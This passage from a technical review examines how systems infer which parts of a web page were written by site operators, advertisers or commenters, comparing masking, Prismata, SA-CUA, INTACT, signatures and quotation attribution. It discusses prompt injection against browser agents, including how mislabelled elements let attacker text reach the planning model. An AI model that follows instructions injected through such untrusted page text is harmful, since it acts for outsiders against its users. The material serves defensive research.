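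Better extraction produces somewhat better models. Ma and colleagues trained one model on text from MinerU-HTML and another on text from Trafilatura, and the first averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks against 49.7% for the second. Those benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, so they don't test whether missing names make a model worse at attribution. They might, because in text like the extracted example page, the speaker changes with no name to mark it, and a model that learns from many such pages has only the wording and the subject to tell it who is speaking.

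Some of the lost information can be recovered because Common Crawl keeps the original HTML. Li and colleagues ran their three extractors on that HTML, and a developer who wanted source tags in pretraining could use it to recover bylines and usernames. But the archived HTML doesn't include the style sheets or the scripts' output, so it can't show everything a visitor saw.

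## Inferring who wrote each part from the page's structure

If a harness gives a language model the full text of a page and asks it to label who wrote each part, the writers can influence the labels through what they write. The writer of span 7 already tries to by claiming to have written the article, and a prompt injection could address the labelling model directly. Untrusted Content Masking, Prismata and SA-CUA try to avoid this by labelling a region from its tags, class names and nesting before a model reads the words in it.

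A page's structure helps show who wrote each part because sites fill their pages from templates. Dana chooses the words of a comment, but the news site's server generates the element around them. The server puts every comment in the same kind of element, under the same parent and usually with the same class name, whatever the comment contains.

### Blanking the text

Nikolić and colleagues designed Untrusted Content Masking mainly for sites whose owners mark outsiders' text themselves. For other sites, a model works out the marks in four steps:

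1. A program opens the page in a browser and lets the scripts finish.
2. It replaces every piece of text with a note of its length, so span 7 becomes "[text:length:41]". It also blanks image descriptions, titles and any parts of links that contain users' words, and it deletes scripts, style rules and vector graphics. Tags, class names, identifiers and roles remain.
3. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 receives the blanked page and a short description of the site. It returns a list of CSS selectors, which are patterns that match elements by tag, class or other attributes. The selector ".post-content", for example, matches every element with that class.
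4. The program shows the model its own list and asks what is missing. After three rounds in total, the program applies the selectors to the real page.

The prompt specifies the smallest elements that hold only outsiders' text, so a good selector for Dana's words would leave out the site's label "Top comment".

The site description is a substantial hint. In the Booking.com example, it states that property owners and guests write the listings and reviews. The model can use the page's structure to locate the reviews, but the information about who writes them comes from the description. Nikolić and colleagues call this inference from "DOM structure alone", which somewhat overstates what the structure contributes.

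To test the selectors, the researchers wrote their own for three sites and compared the two lists. They counted types of element, so 200 comments with the same tag and class count once. They also accepted a match if one list selected an element and the other selected its parent or child. The table gives the average of three runs, as percentages of all the types that either list selected.

| Site | Marked by both lists | Marked only by the model | Marked only by hand | F1 |
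|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 78.4 | 15.8 | 5.8 | 0.879 |
| Reddit | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.997 |
| GitLab | 72.4 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 0.840 |

F1 is twice the agreed share, divided by the sum of that number and the shares of the two kinds of disagreement. For Booking, this gives 2 × 78.4 / (2 × 78.4 + 15.8 + 5.8) = 156.8 / 178.4, or 0.879.

The share of untrusted types the model missed is more informative. It was about 7% on Booking (5.8 out of 84.2) and about 11% on GitLab. A missed type can be a single element or every comment on the page, and the scores are the same in either case.

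### Fixing each label before reading on

Prismata lets the labelling model read text, but is designed to fix each label first. It starts at the root of the DOM and works down one level at a time. At each element, the model receives only that element and its ancestors. It then chooses one of Prismata's four kinds of owner, and the program locks that label before revealing the next level.

Villa and Tan took this design from the Biba model, a 1977 set of rules for protecting trustworthy data from less trustworthy data. An element's label may not depend on material further down the tree, and no element may have a more trusted label than its parent.

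Suppose the news site keeps its comments in a section with the class "comments". When the descent reaches that section, the class name indicates users' text, so Prismata labels the section and everything inside it "user". The model labels Dana's comment and span 7 without reading them. If the class were "x7f2" and nothing else indicated that the section held users' text, the descent would continue until the model had to read the comment itself to decide who wrote it.

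Villa and Tan studied how often this happens on 5,664 pages. Half came from Common Crawl, one from each of 2,832 popular domains, and half from Mind2Web, a dataset of recorded tasks on real websites. The pages had 90,408 paths from the root to an untrusted element, but only 1,086 of those elements contained something an agent could click or fill in. They concentrated on the 1,086 because Prismata also determines which controls an agent may use. It does this by reading the path to each control, so untrusted text can distort the result only if it lies on that path.

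In 992 of the 1,086 cases, a class name, heading or similar clue came before the control. Of the 94 without an earlier clue, 79 were ordinary links, which Villa and Tan consider low-risk because following a link shouldn't change anything on a well-built site. The other 15 were buttons, form fields and other controls.

Villa and Tan express the 94 cases as 0.10% of all the paths. That is a fair measure of how often Prismata's two protections both fail, but it is not very informative about authorship, because 89,322 of the paths count as safe simply for leading to no control, whether or not they have a clue. For authorship, the better figure is 94 of the 1,086 paths that do lead to a control, or 8.7%, and even that covers only the small minority of untrusted elements that contain one.

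### How far to trust the corpus

Two language models produced the labels behind these figures. The first marked the elements that didn't belong to the site's developer, and the second read the path to each marked element and located the first clue. Villa and Tan refined the first model's prompt against pages they had checked by hand, but they report no error rate for the finished corpus.

A model is most likely to miss a user's text when nothing around it indicates that a user wrote it. Missed text isn't counted, so the count of 94 paths without a clue is probably too low. If the model had missed 500 more such paths, only about half a percent of the corpus, the share without a clue would rise from 8.7% to 37%. The second model's task was also easier than Prismata's is in use, because it looked for clues on paths already identified to it as leading to untrusted text.

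The finding that untrusted elements rarely contain controls is more robust. A fixed list of criteria, such as whether an element is a link or a form field, determines what counts as a control. Only a large and unrepresentative set of missed elements would change the 1.2% figure much.

A separate study compared Prismata's labels with a person's. A security expert labelled 20 pages from WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites for testing agents, and spent about an hour on each. Four pages came from each of five sites. Villa and Tan then ran Prismata twice on every page, once with the expert's labels and once with a model's, and compared the elements that remained available to the agent:

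- Precision is the share of the elements allowed under the model's labels that the expert's labels also allowed. All six models they tested scored above 93%.
- Recall is the share of the elements allowed under the expert's labels that the model's labels also allowed. GPT-5.4-nano had the lowest recall, 82.69%, and the highest precision, 98.69%.
- F1 was above 87% for every model. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest, 95.14%.

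These are good results, but they don't validate the corpus, because a different model labelled it with a different prompt. They also combine judgements about who owns an element and what the agent may do with it, so a model could confuse a seller with a reviewer without lowering its score if the agent's task allowed both. With one expert and five sites, the study is better suited to ranking the six models than to predicting how often Prismata would be wrong on an unfamiliar site.

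### What a wrong label costs

A labelling system can fail to mark an outsider's text, which is a leak, or wrongly mark the operator's own text as an outsider's. F1 weights these errors equally, but their consequences for an agent are very different. A leak lets an attacker's text reach the model that plans the agent's actions. When Nikolić and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a single element as trusted, 6% of the attacks in their test succeeded, up from none. The opposite error hides the operator's text, so the agent loses a menu or a button and perhaps fails its task.

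The difference can be turned into a rule. Let *p* be the probability that an outsider wrote a passage, *L* the cost of a leak and *H* the cost of hiding the passage needlessly. Showing the passage has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and hiding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *H*. Showing it is better only if

*p* < *H* / (*L* + *H*).

If leaking an outsider's passage is 99 times as bad as hiding a passage needlessly, the system should show a passage only when the chance that an outsider wrote it is below 1%.

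The consequences of each kind of error also determine which score matters. Low recall means leaks in the masking test, which counts untrusted elements, but low precision means leaks in Prismata's validation study, which counts the elements that get through. A cautious designer would want GPT-5.4-nano's combination of high precision and low recall in that study.

Naming the speaker requires a different balance between errors than security does, because both errors are serious. Attributing Dana's words to the site gives them authority they lack, and a model might ignore the site's republication notice if it is attributed to a user. A system tuned for security will often make the second mistake.

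### Revealing only what a rule allows

Seip and colleagues built SA-CUA to hide everything that its rules don't match, so a forgotten rule only hides something harmless. They chose this design because a leak does more harm. Masking leaks content whenever a selector is forgotten, because it shows everything that its selectors don't match.

SA-CUA works from the accessibility tree, which allows it to cover desktop programs as well as web pages. Its version of the tree keeps each element's identifier and class name. A language model writes the rules in advance, in four calls:

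1. The model receives only the site's address and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
2. It receives the page's tree with all names and text replaced by their lengths, and proposes rules for what to trust.
3. It learns how many elements each rule covers and revises the list, dropping rules that are too broad or cover nothing.
4. It reads the page's real text for the first time and checks that the operator wrote everything each rule covers. At this stage it can delete rules but not add any.

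A rule identifies a container by its role, identifier or class, and includes a note on what the container holds. One of Seip and colleagues' examples marks the element with the class "s-topbar" as trusted, with a note that it is the top navigation bar. A rule can also mark a single kind of element inside users' content as trusted, such as the vote buttons below a post. With such a rule, SA-CUA could keep "Top comment" as the site's own words inside Dana's comment, if the label has a different role from the comment's text.

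The fourth call exposes the model to outsiders' text, but the rules are already fixed by then, so the most an attacker could do is persuade it to keep a bad one. Seip and colleagues measured the check's effect by switching it off. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna writing the rules, 6 of the 6,467 untrusted free-text elements stayed visible without the check, and none did with it. The check also made SA-CUA hide more of the operator text, 61.8% instead of 54.7%.

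### Zero leaks and their price

SA-CUA leaked 0% of untrusted free text, while masking leaked 44.1% with the same model. Seip and colleagues hand-labelled screen elements from 160 captures of web pages and desktop programs. Masking needs a DOM, so they compared the two methods only on the 115 web captures, which came from sites such as Booking.com, Stack Overflow, GitHub and Wikipedia.

The leak rate is the share of untrusted free-text elements that a method left visible. Free text means anything that isn't limited to a form such as a price or a date. The table also gives the share of the operator's own elements that each method hid.

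| Model writing the rules | Method | Untrusted free text left visible | Operator's elements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Untrusted Content Masking | 44.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Untrusted Content Masking | 36.7% | 4.7% |

With Qwen3.8-27B, SA-CUA hid about 7,400 of the 9,640 operator elements in the web captures, along with nearly all of the 4,963 untrusted elements. Roughly 60% of what it hid was therefore the operator's own content, and even with GPT-5.6-Luna the figure is a little over half. The leak rate doesn't capture this, because hiding the whole page would also give a leak rate of 0%. Since an element may be hidden even if no user wrote it, a hidden element should normally get (site, unknown) in the chain notation.

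Masking leaked far more here than the 7% to 11% of types it missed on Booking and GitLab in its designers' own test. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Seip and colleagues counted every element separately, so one missed type can produce dozens of leaks. They also used different models, more sites and a broader definition of user-generated content. Masking was a rival method, and they had to adapt it by matching its selectors to screen elements by position. The comparison is good evidence that a list of things to hide can miss a lot, but 44.1% is not a general error rate for masking.

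Finding no leaks in 160 captures is compatible, at 95% confidence, with leaks on almost 2% of pages, and that calculation assumes the captures are independent, although many come from the same site. The main comparison also scored SA-CUA on the same page it wrote its rules for. In use, it saves the rules and applies them to other pages whose addresses follow the same pattern, such as all the posts on a forum. Seip and colleagues tested this by applying rules written for one capture to another. Rules from a page with the same address pattern leaked nothing, but rules from a different kind of page on the same site left 4.8% of untrusted free text visible, probably because a container that holds the site's words on one kind of page can hold users' words on another.

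### Meaningless class names

Many sites generate their class names automatically. Most class names on Booking look like "ss133neaa", and Nikolić and colleagues describe the site as their hardest case. The model still found most of the untrusted types there, using the few meaningful attributes and the general layout. GitLab scored lower than Booking, so readable class names can't be the only thing that matters.

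Prismata depends more on meaningful names than masking does, because it needs a clue in the elements above the text. It hides siblings and children, so it can't use the overall layout. Without a clue, the labelling model ends up reading the disputed text. Accessibility attributes help if the developers added them. Villa and Tan don't report separate results for sites with generated names.

When SA-CUA can't identify a region, the region stays hidden. Generated names can also change when a site updates its code. An old masking selector would then no longer match the comments, so they would become visible, while an old SA-CUA rule would no longer match the menu, so it would be hidden.

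### The sponsored paragraph

Span 5 is harder for all three methods because the advertiser's script inserted an ordinary paragraph among the article's other paragraphs. Blanking removes the wording that might reveal an advertisement, and deleting the scripts removes the advertiser's address, which leaves only a paragraph of a certain length. A selector for the article's paragraphs would match both the advertisement and the reporter's sentences, so masking has to hide or show them together.

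Every element above the paragraph belongs to the site, so Prismata would find nothing suspicious on the way down and would then let the labelling model read the paragraph. The model might recognise an advertisement from its wording, which is impossible after blanking, but it would then be basing its label partly on the advertiser's own words. Villa and Tan exclude such cases by assuming that any script from an attacker runs in an isolated frame, but ordinary advertising doesn't always run in one. Iqbal found that, on average, 36.4% of a page's third-party elements are created by outside scripts inside the site's own document. Villa and Tan's corpus also provides little information about these elements, because the half that comes from Common Crawl lacks the scripts' output.

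SA-CUA keeps the paragraph hidden, along with the reporter's text, unless a rule marks the article as trusted, in which case the paragraph inherits that trust. The final check might catch an advertisement that was on the page when the model wrote the rules, but it would miss one that appears later on another article with the same layout. SA-CUA also drops any rule that covers more than half of a page's elements, and it withholds trust from elements that lie outside their container's area on the screen. Neither safeguard would necessarily help here, because span 5 is inside the article in both the tree and the layout.

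### The reply that claims to be the reporter's

Hiding the text works best on span 7. The masking model's input shows the reply only as 41 characters inside a comment. Prismata assigns the label at the level of the comment section, and SA-CUA has no basis for treating anything there as trusted. The commenter's claim to have written the article doesn't affect any of the three.

A site may also repeat a comment elsewhere, such as in a "Latest comments" box that a rule marks as trusted because it is part of the sidebar. To guard against this, SA-CUA treats both elements as untrusted when the same text of four or more characters appears in a trusted element and an untrusted one. On the example page, Dana quotes the article's sentence "The bridge reopens on 12 May." If the article's copy is a separate element, Dana's quotation would cause SA-CUA to hide the reporter's original. That loss is reasonable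 for the sake of security, but the attribution is wrong, because quoting a sentence doesn't change who wrote it.

None of the methods can verify that the reporter wrote span 7. If the site gave staff replies a special class name, that clue would remain after blanking, but the labels have no category for a verified author.

### Asking the site instead

Some researchers, including Zverev, an author of the masking paper, doubt that structure can ever be enough. In *SPIDES*, a defence for browser agents, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that only a website's operator can label individual elements, because only the operator knows where each piece of content came from. Operators mark the elements, and an unmarked element takes the label of its nearest marked ancestor. If no ancestor is marked, the element counts as trusted, so forgetting to mark the comments causes the same kind of leak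 as a missing selector.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, assume that the agent's software already separates trusted from untrusted elements correctly, and study how to act safely given that separation. Their security guarantee would not cover an advertisement mislabelled as part of the article.

Zverev and colleagues also built 28 linked test websites with a known label for every element. Researchers could use these sites to compare the three inference methods without relying on another model's labels. However, purpose-built pages may well have tidier markup than the sites where these methods struggle.

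## Recording and certifying who wrote each part

Even a careful model has to do some guessing when it labels a page from its structure. A browser can remove some of this guesswork by recording which script writes each element as the page loads. Sites and authors can remove more by declaring who wrote what, though a declaration can be trusted only as far as the party that makes it.

### Recording which script wrote an element

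Iqbal built INTACT to keep this record:

1. Before a page loads, INTACT registers a script of its own, which runs in every frame ahead of the page's scripts. It replaces the browser functions that create, insert or change elements with wrappers, which do the same job and also make a note.
2. When one of the page's scripts calls such a function, the wrapper reads the call stack, which lists the functions now running and the files they came from. The first script address below the wrapper identifies the script responsible.
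3. INTACT stores the script's address, its registrable domain and a hash of its code. The hash is a short fingerprint that distinguishes different scripts served from the same address.
4. Each element gets separate entries for the script that created it, the script that inserted it, and the parties that changed its text, its attributes or its listeners (code that reacts to clicks and typing).

Some code has no address because another script assembled it as text and then ran it. INTACT gives this code an artificial address that points to the script that assembled it. It also deletes any address that the page's code declares for itself, so one script can't pose as another. If the call stack contains no usable address, INTACT marks the change as unattributed and treats it as untrusted. This happened to 1.58% of the elements that scripts created or changed in Iqbal's crawl. In the chain notation,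 their chain would be (site, unknown).

Iqbal tested INTACT on 24 constructed cases with known authorship, including delayed code and scripts that load other scripts, and it attributed all of them correctly. However, the wrappers run inside the page with the same powers as the page's own scripts, so a hostile script could alter them. Iqbal assumes none does, and proposes moving the wrappers into the browser, where scripts can't reach them. INTACT also has to be running before the page loads, so it can't recover anything from saved HTML.

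### What the browser misses

In September 2026, Iqbal crawled the home pages of 1,386 popular websites to compare INTACT with what the browser can tell by itself. The sites covered fifteen categories, from news to health, and the crawl yielded 1,270 usable pages. Without INTACT, an element counts as a third party's only if it is in a third party's frame or loads a file, such as an image, from a third party.

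The browser alone identified 10% of the elements on an average page as third-party. With INTACT's records, the figure was 22.7%. Across all pages combined, the browser missed 58.7% of third-party elements. News sites had the highest share of third-party elements of any category, at 34.3%. Using the browser alone, that share was 18.3%.

Many of the missed elements are ones an agent could use:

| What the third-party element can do | Elements found | Missed by the browser | Pages with a missed element |
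|---|---|---|---|
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Open another page | 176,996 | 75.6% | 65.0% |

An agent that trusts everything the browser attributes to the site would therefore trust an outsider's text field on two pages in five.

These figures show whose code created or changed an element, which doesn't always match who wrote its text. If an analytics company's script attaches a listener to the site's menu button, INTACT counts the button as third-party, even though the site chose its label. Elements that third parties only changed make up about a tenth of the third-party elements on an average page, so most of the gap would remain without them. A system for attributing text could use only the entries for creation and text.

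The domain can also be misleading. When Iqbal planned tasks for an agent on these pages, 112 of the plans used a third-party element. In 22, the "third party" was another of the site's own domains. In 58, it was a consent manager, a company whose script creates and displays the cookie dialog, though the site may well have approved or written the wording.

### The advertisement and the comment

INTACT was built to catch text like span 5, the sponsored paragraph. When the advertiser's script creates the paragraph, the wrapper finds the advertiser's address on the call stack and records its domain as the creator. The script then adds the text and inserts the paragraph into the article, and the wrappers record the same domain for both steps. The chain is (site, advertiser), regardless of the paragraph's wording or appearance.

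Span 6 leaves no such record. Dana's comment is already in the file the server sends, so the browser's parser creates the elements and no script calls a wrapper. INTACT assigns elements without a record to the document's owner, the site. Iqbal assumes that the site is honest. That assumption is workable for catching hostile third-party scripts, but here it means Dana's comment gets the same status as the menu.

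Methods that read the page's structure make the opposite mistake, catching the comment and missing the advertisement. The two kinds of evidence can be combined by using INTACT's record when it names an outside party and the structural label otherwise:

| Span | INTACT | Structure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, the reporter's sentence | Site | Site | Site |
| 5, the sponsored paragraph | Advertiser's domain | Site | Advertiser's domain |
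| 6, Dana's comment | Site | A user | A user |

This simple rule would fail if an outside company's script displayed the comments, because INTACT would name that company. In that case, a system should keep both the structural label, which identifies the speaker, and INTACT's record, which shows how the words reached the page. Iqbal suggests that other defences could build on INTACT's records but did not test those records together with structural labels. The crawl covered only home pages, which seldom have comment threads, so it doesn't show how much of users' text INTACT would credit to sites.

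A record can correctly identify the third party that supplied a piece of text without identifying who wrote it. Iqbal built a demonstration page on which four insurers each supply a quote through their own script. One insurer is honest, but its script passes on promotional text from brokers, and an attacker has submitted some of that text. INTACT attributes the attacker's words to the insurer.

### Labels that sites declare

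A site has several ways to declare in the page's code which words came from its staff and which came from a comment form.

The simplest are the "ugc" and "sponsored" values that Google recommends for links. Google introduced them in 2019 to supplement "nofollow", an older value for links that search engines should not treat as endorsements, and said it would treat all three as "hints". In *Evolving "nofollow"*, a short note on the announcement, Willison complained that Google was very unclear about the effect of these hints. HTTP Archive (2025), an annual survey of web page code, found each new value on about 0.5% of mobile pages, compared with 32.3% for "nofollow".

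Many pages have no comments or paid links, so the new values must appear on more than 0.5% of the pages that do. But "nofollow" is popular, which suggests that most sites use this general value when they don't want to endorse a link, and it doesn't distinguish a reader's link from an advertiser's.

Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for structured data, can express much more. Its Comment type has fields for a comment's text, its author and the item it replies to, and articles can also have an author field. If the news site used these fields, a program could read Dana's account name from the code. HTTP Archive found structured data on half of all home pages, but the most common type, WebSite, describes the site as a whole. On inner pages, where most articles and comments are, the most common type is ListItem, which describes an entry in a list.

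Structured data is also often separate from the text it describes. JSON-LD, which sits in its own block of code, appears on 37% of mobile inner pages, while microdata, which labels the elements themselves, appears on 19%. A program that finds Dana's comment in a JSON-LD block still has to locate the same words in the page's visible text.

HTTP Archive counts these labels without checking whether they are true, but some of its findings suggest that sites don't maintain them carefully. WebSite markup is meant for home pages, yet it is the third most common type on inner pages, probably because publishing software copies it everywhere. SearchAction, another of the most common types, supports a search feature that Google retired in November 2024. Markup from a template can be reliable for comments, since the software tracks which form the text came from, but it can be wrong for a republished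 article if the software lists the employee who posted it as the author.

ARIA tags, which are labels for assistive software, mostly describe what an element does, not who wrote it. Nikolić and colleagues note that OpenAI asks site owners to add these tags so that the agent in its Atlas browser can use their pages more reliably. Some accessibility labels are also empty. HTTP Archive found that on a quarter of mobile pages, at least 58% of the images have a blank description. A blank is correct for a decorative image, but it gives a model no information.

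Owners could instead mark untrusted regions for agents. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 CSS selectors per site to cover GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. This shows that the work is small, but they wrote the selectors themselves, so it doesn't show that owners will do it. Iqbal doubts that they will, because sites have been slow to adopt even established security measures. So far, only about 2% of sites have llms.txt, a file in which a site can address language models directly, and most of those have it because a plugin for their publishing software created it. The low figure gives some support to Iqbal's doubt, but trust labels might also spread through software if the programs that generate comment sections added them by default.

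A site's incentives also affect which labels are likely to be true. Marking comments as users' text has little downside for a site and protects it from seeming to endorse them. But advertisers may pay less for an advertisement that is marked, so a missing "sponsored" label is weak evidence that nobody paid for a passage.

### Signed credentials

A digital signature lets an author or publisher vouch for a text without relying on the site that displays it. The signer computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone changes the text, the check fails.

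C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an industry specification best known for labelling images, combines statements about a file's history with a signature in a manifest. Its trust model is based on the signer's identity. The documentation of a *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three ways to attach a manifest to text under version 2.4 of the specification: in a comment block, in an HTML script or link element, or in invisible characters within the text. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, so the credential could stay with an article when another site republishes it.

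If the *Gazette* signed its article, a browser could confirm that spans 3 and 4 match what the *Gazette* published, even without the republication notice. But if one signature covered both the headline and the article, the site's edit to the headline would invalidate it for both, so the *Gazette* would have to sign them separately.

If the news site signs the whole page instead, the signature has the same limitation as INTACT. It covers everything in the server's file, including Dana's comment, and identifies the site as the signer. It doesn't cover span 5, because the advertiser's script adds that paragraph later.

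A signature also doesn't prove that the signer wrote the words or that the words are true. Signatures would be most useful for span 7. If the writer of the reply signed it with a key that the *Gazette* lists as the reporter's, a system could replace "unknown" in the chain with the reporter's name.

Tools for signing web text are at an early stage. One of them, writerslogic's *c2pa-html*, is at version 0.1.0. It puts a manifest into an HTML page and ties it to the document.

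### Why a text cannot prove its own origin

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish three kinds of provenance:

- Claimed provenance is what a text says about its own origin, such as "I wrote this article" in span 7.
- Role-based provenance is the position of a message in the conversation format, such as the tool role.
- Authenticated provenance is an origin that someone has established outside the text.

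Models respond to the first two even if nobody has verified them. All nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic were more persuaded by a wrong answer when it appeared as a tool's output than as a user's remark. The models also accepted a wrong number more often from a user who mentioned a calculator than from one who only stated a belief. A web page arrives in the tool role, so models may give Dana's comment that extra credibility even if Dana does nothing deceptive.

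Their central argument is that a model cannot establish a message's origin from text that an impostor can also write. Suppose a reply comes either from the reporter or from an impostor, with equal probability, and the model has only the text. Let *Q*₁ be the probability distribution of texts the reporter might write, and *Q*₀ the distribution of texts the impostor might write. The lowest error rate that any reader can achieve is

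½ × (1 − TV(*Q*₁, *Q*₀)).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose the only useful clue is that real reporters give their job title in 90% of replies and impostors in 10%. The distance is then 0.8, and the best possible error rate is 10%. Once impostors notice the pattern and also give a job title in 90% of replies, the distance falls to 0 and the error rate rises to 50%, the same as guessing. A more capable model can't do better, because the two kinds of text no longer differ. Any extra credibility the model gives reporters now also goes to impostors.

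This argument doesn't apply to a verified tag, because the impostor can't produce it. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a message authentication code, a short code that a program computes from a message and a secret key. A second program with the key recomputes the code and compares the two. Without the key, an impostor has almost no chance of producing the right code, so the distance is close to 1 and the error rate is close to 0.

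The check and the report of its result both have to happen outside the text. If the harness marked a comment as authentic by adding the word "verified" to it, any commenter could fake the mark by typing the same word. The site would also have to tag each comment separately to authenticate Dana's account. A single code computed over the browsing tool's whole output would prove that the tool had fetched the page, but not who wrote each of the eight spans.

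Whether evidence counts as outside the text depends on the writer. The table shows who could fake each kind of evidence on the example page, assuming the site strips HTML tags from comments.

| Evidence | Dana | The advertiser's script | The site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim in the wording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class names and nesting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Link values and structured data | No | Yes | Yes |
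| INTACT's record | No | Only by tampering with the wrappers | Yes, by delivering an outsider's text itself |
| The *Gazette*'s signature | No | No | No |

Class names are therefore good evidence against a commenter who pretends to be the site, but poor evidence against an advertiser who does the same. The argument also applies only to writers who want to be mistaken for someone else. Most commenters don't, so wording can still be useful evidence of who wrote what in an ordinary thread.

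### Carrying the record into the answer

Readers of a model's answer get little use from a record of who wrote each span if that record is lost when the model writes. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Lenovo's security lab that attaches source records to each sentence an agent produces. Each record contains the type of source (such as a web page, the user's prompt or a tool), its specific origin (such as a web address), and a confidence between 0 and 1. Every input sentence starts with a confidence of 1.

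LMLineage runs alongside the agent and never looks inside the model. For each output sentence, it does the following:

1. It searches each input document for the passage whose words best match the sentence. It compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a paraphrase can still match.
2. It compares the sentence as a whole with the best passage from each document and selects the document with the highest similarity.
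3. The sentence inherits that passage's records, with each confidence multiplied by the similarity. The remainder goes to the model's own knowledge.

In one recorded session, a sentence was attributed to the user's prompt with 72% confidence and to the model with 28%. Records carry over into later turns, so if the agent reused that sentence with a similarity of 0.8, the confidence that it came from the user's prompt would fall to 0.72 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

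Hou and colleagues tested LMLineage on three models' answers to ten Chinese questions. It identified the correct type of source (web, prompt or model) for 79% of GPT-4o mini's sentences, 72% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 66% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. These figures are rough, because the reference labels came from 71 sentences that a fourth model wrote in answer to the same questions. In longer sessions assembled from the same material, accuracy was between 55% and 63%. LMLineage's confidences are unreliable as probabilities, differing from its actual accuracy by about 45 percentage points on average when it chose between types of source.

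Even if the source records are perfect, the link from source to answer is inferred from similarity, and a passage can resemble a sentence the model would have written anyway. Hou and colleagues treat detecting attacks as out of scope and have not tested whether a writer could craft text to attract or avoid a match.

As tested, LMLineage treats a web page as one source, so all eight spans would have the same record. Its format could instead hold a speaker chain for each span, but matching the model's output to a span would still be difficult on the example page. If the model answers "The bridge reopens on 12 May", that sentence matches the reporter's original and Dana's quotation of it equally well, so the choice between their chains would be arbitrary.

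## Attributing quotations, comments and replies from the wording

If a harness gives a model only plain text, the model can't see the class names or any record of which script wrote what, but it can still use the wording. Writers usually introduce the people they quote, commenters often sign their posts, and people differ in how they write. Most research on these clues uses novels, chat logs or documents that researchers mixed from several authors' texts, and web pages differ from all of these.

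### Finding the speaker of a quotation

Quotation attribution is the task of working out who said each quotation in a text. It has three steps:

1. Find where the quotation begins and ends.
2. Find a mention of the speaker, which can be a name, a pronoun or a description such as "the engineer".
3. Resolve the mention to a person. This relies on coreference resolution, which groups all the mentions of one person.

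Suppose span 4 of the example page reads: "The old joints had worn through," she said. A system has to find the quoted words, identify "she" as the speaker, and link "she" to the engineer, whom the reporter introduced in the previous sentence.

Researchers often test these systems on the Project Dialogism Novel Corpus (PDNC), a collection of 22 classic English novels in which people labelled the speakers of more than 35,000 quotations. Each quotation has one of three types:

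- Explicit: the narrator names the speaker.
- Anaphoric: the narrator uses a pronoun or a description, as in "she said".
- Implicit: the narrator doesn't introduce the speaker at all, which is common in long dialogues.

Michel, Attali and Epure (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, reached 94.5% accuracy on PDNC, the best result so far. Their method, joint scoring, takes up to 2,000 tokens of a novel at once and attributes every quotation in that stretch:

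1. BookNLP, a program for analysing novels, finds the mentions of characters and groups those that refer to the same one.
2. A language model called ModernBERT computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. The vectors of the first and last tokens represent each quotation and each mention.
3. A small neural network computes a score *s*(*q*, *m*) for every quotation *q* and mention *m*.
4. The program attributes each quotation to the character behind its highest-scoring mention.

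Training increases this fraction for each quotation:

(sum of e^*s*(*q*, *m*) over the true speaker's mentions) / (sum of e^*s*(*q*, *m*) over all mentions)

Suppose a passage mentions the engineer twice, with scores of 2 and 1, and the mayor once, with a score of 0. If the engineer is the speaker, the fraction is (e² + e¹) / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or about 0.91. Both mentions of the engineer count towards it, so the model doesn't have to learn to pick one over the other.

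The table gives accuracy in percent. Direct scoring uses the same language model but processes a separate piece of text for each quotation. BookNLP+ is an earlier system, and Llama 3 8B is a small general-purpose language model from 2024.

| Method | All quotations | Explicit | Anaphoric | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint scoring | 94.5 | 99.3 | 95.5 | 89.3 |
| Direct scoring | 92.6 | 98.9 | 91.6 | 86.9 |
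| Llama 3 8B | 89.8 | 94.9 | 93.1 | 81.8 |
| BookNLP+ | 78.5 | 98.6 | 70.2 | 66.4 |

Attributing explicit quotations is close to solved, but implicit ones are still hard, and even joint scoring gets more than one in ten wrong. Pronouns and descriptions matter too. When Michel and colleagues let the model choose only among names, with 1,000 tokens of context, overall accuracy fell from 93.5% to 85.0%.

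Joint scoring takes less than half a second per novel, not counting BookNLP's processing time, while Llama 3 8B takes between 7 and 47 minutes. The gain in speed is better established than the gain in accuracy, because Michel and colleagues didn't test a recent large model.

The PDNC test is also easier than ordinary use. Every system receives a correct list of the characters, and the main scores cover only characters with at least ten mentions. Michel and colleagues ran a second test on LitBank, which contains the openings of 100 books, without providing a character list. Joint scoring got 77.5 on this test, compared with 68.1 for standard BookNLP. These scores measure how well a system groups quotations by speaker, so they can't be compared directly with the 94.5%, but they are much further from perfect.

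### Direct, indirect and partial quotation

Reporters normally identify a source close to the quotation, which should make a news article easier than a novel in this respect. But a source like the engineer may appear in only one paragraph, and the main PDNC scores leave out speakers with so few mentions.

The first step is also harder in news. Dialogue in novels usually has quotation marks around it, while reporters often restate what a source said:

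| Form | Example | Whose wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The old joints had worn through," the engineer said. | The engineer's, inside the quotation marks |
| Indirect | The engineer said that the old joints had worn through. | The reporter's |
| Partial | The engineer called the old joints "a disgrace". | The engineer's for two words, otherwise the reporter's |

An indirect quotation has no closing mark, so its end can be ambiguous. In the sentence "The engineer said the old joints had worn through and the council had ignored two warnings," the engineer may have accused the council, or the reporter may have added a fact from the council's files. A model that guesses wrong either attributes to the engineer an accusation the engineer didn't make or presents the engineer's opinion as something the reporter established.

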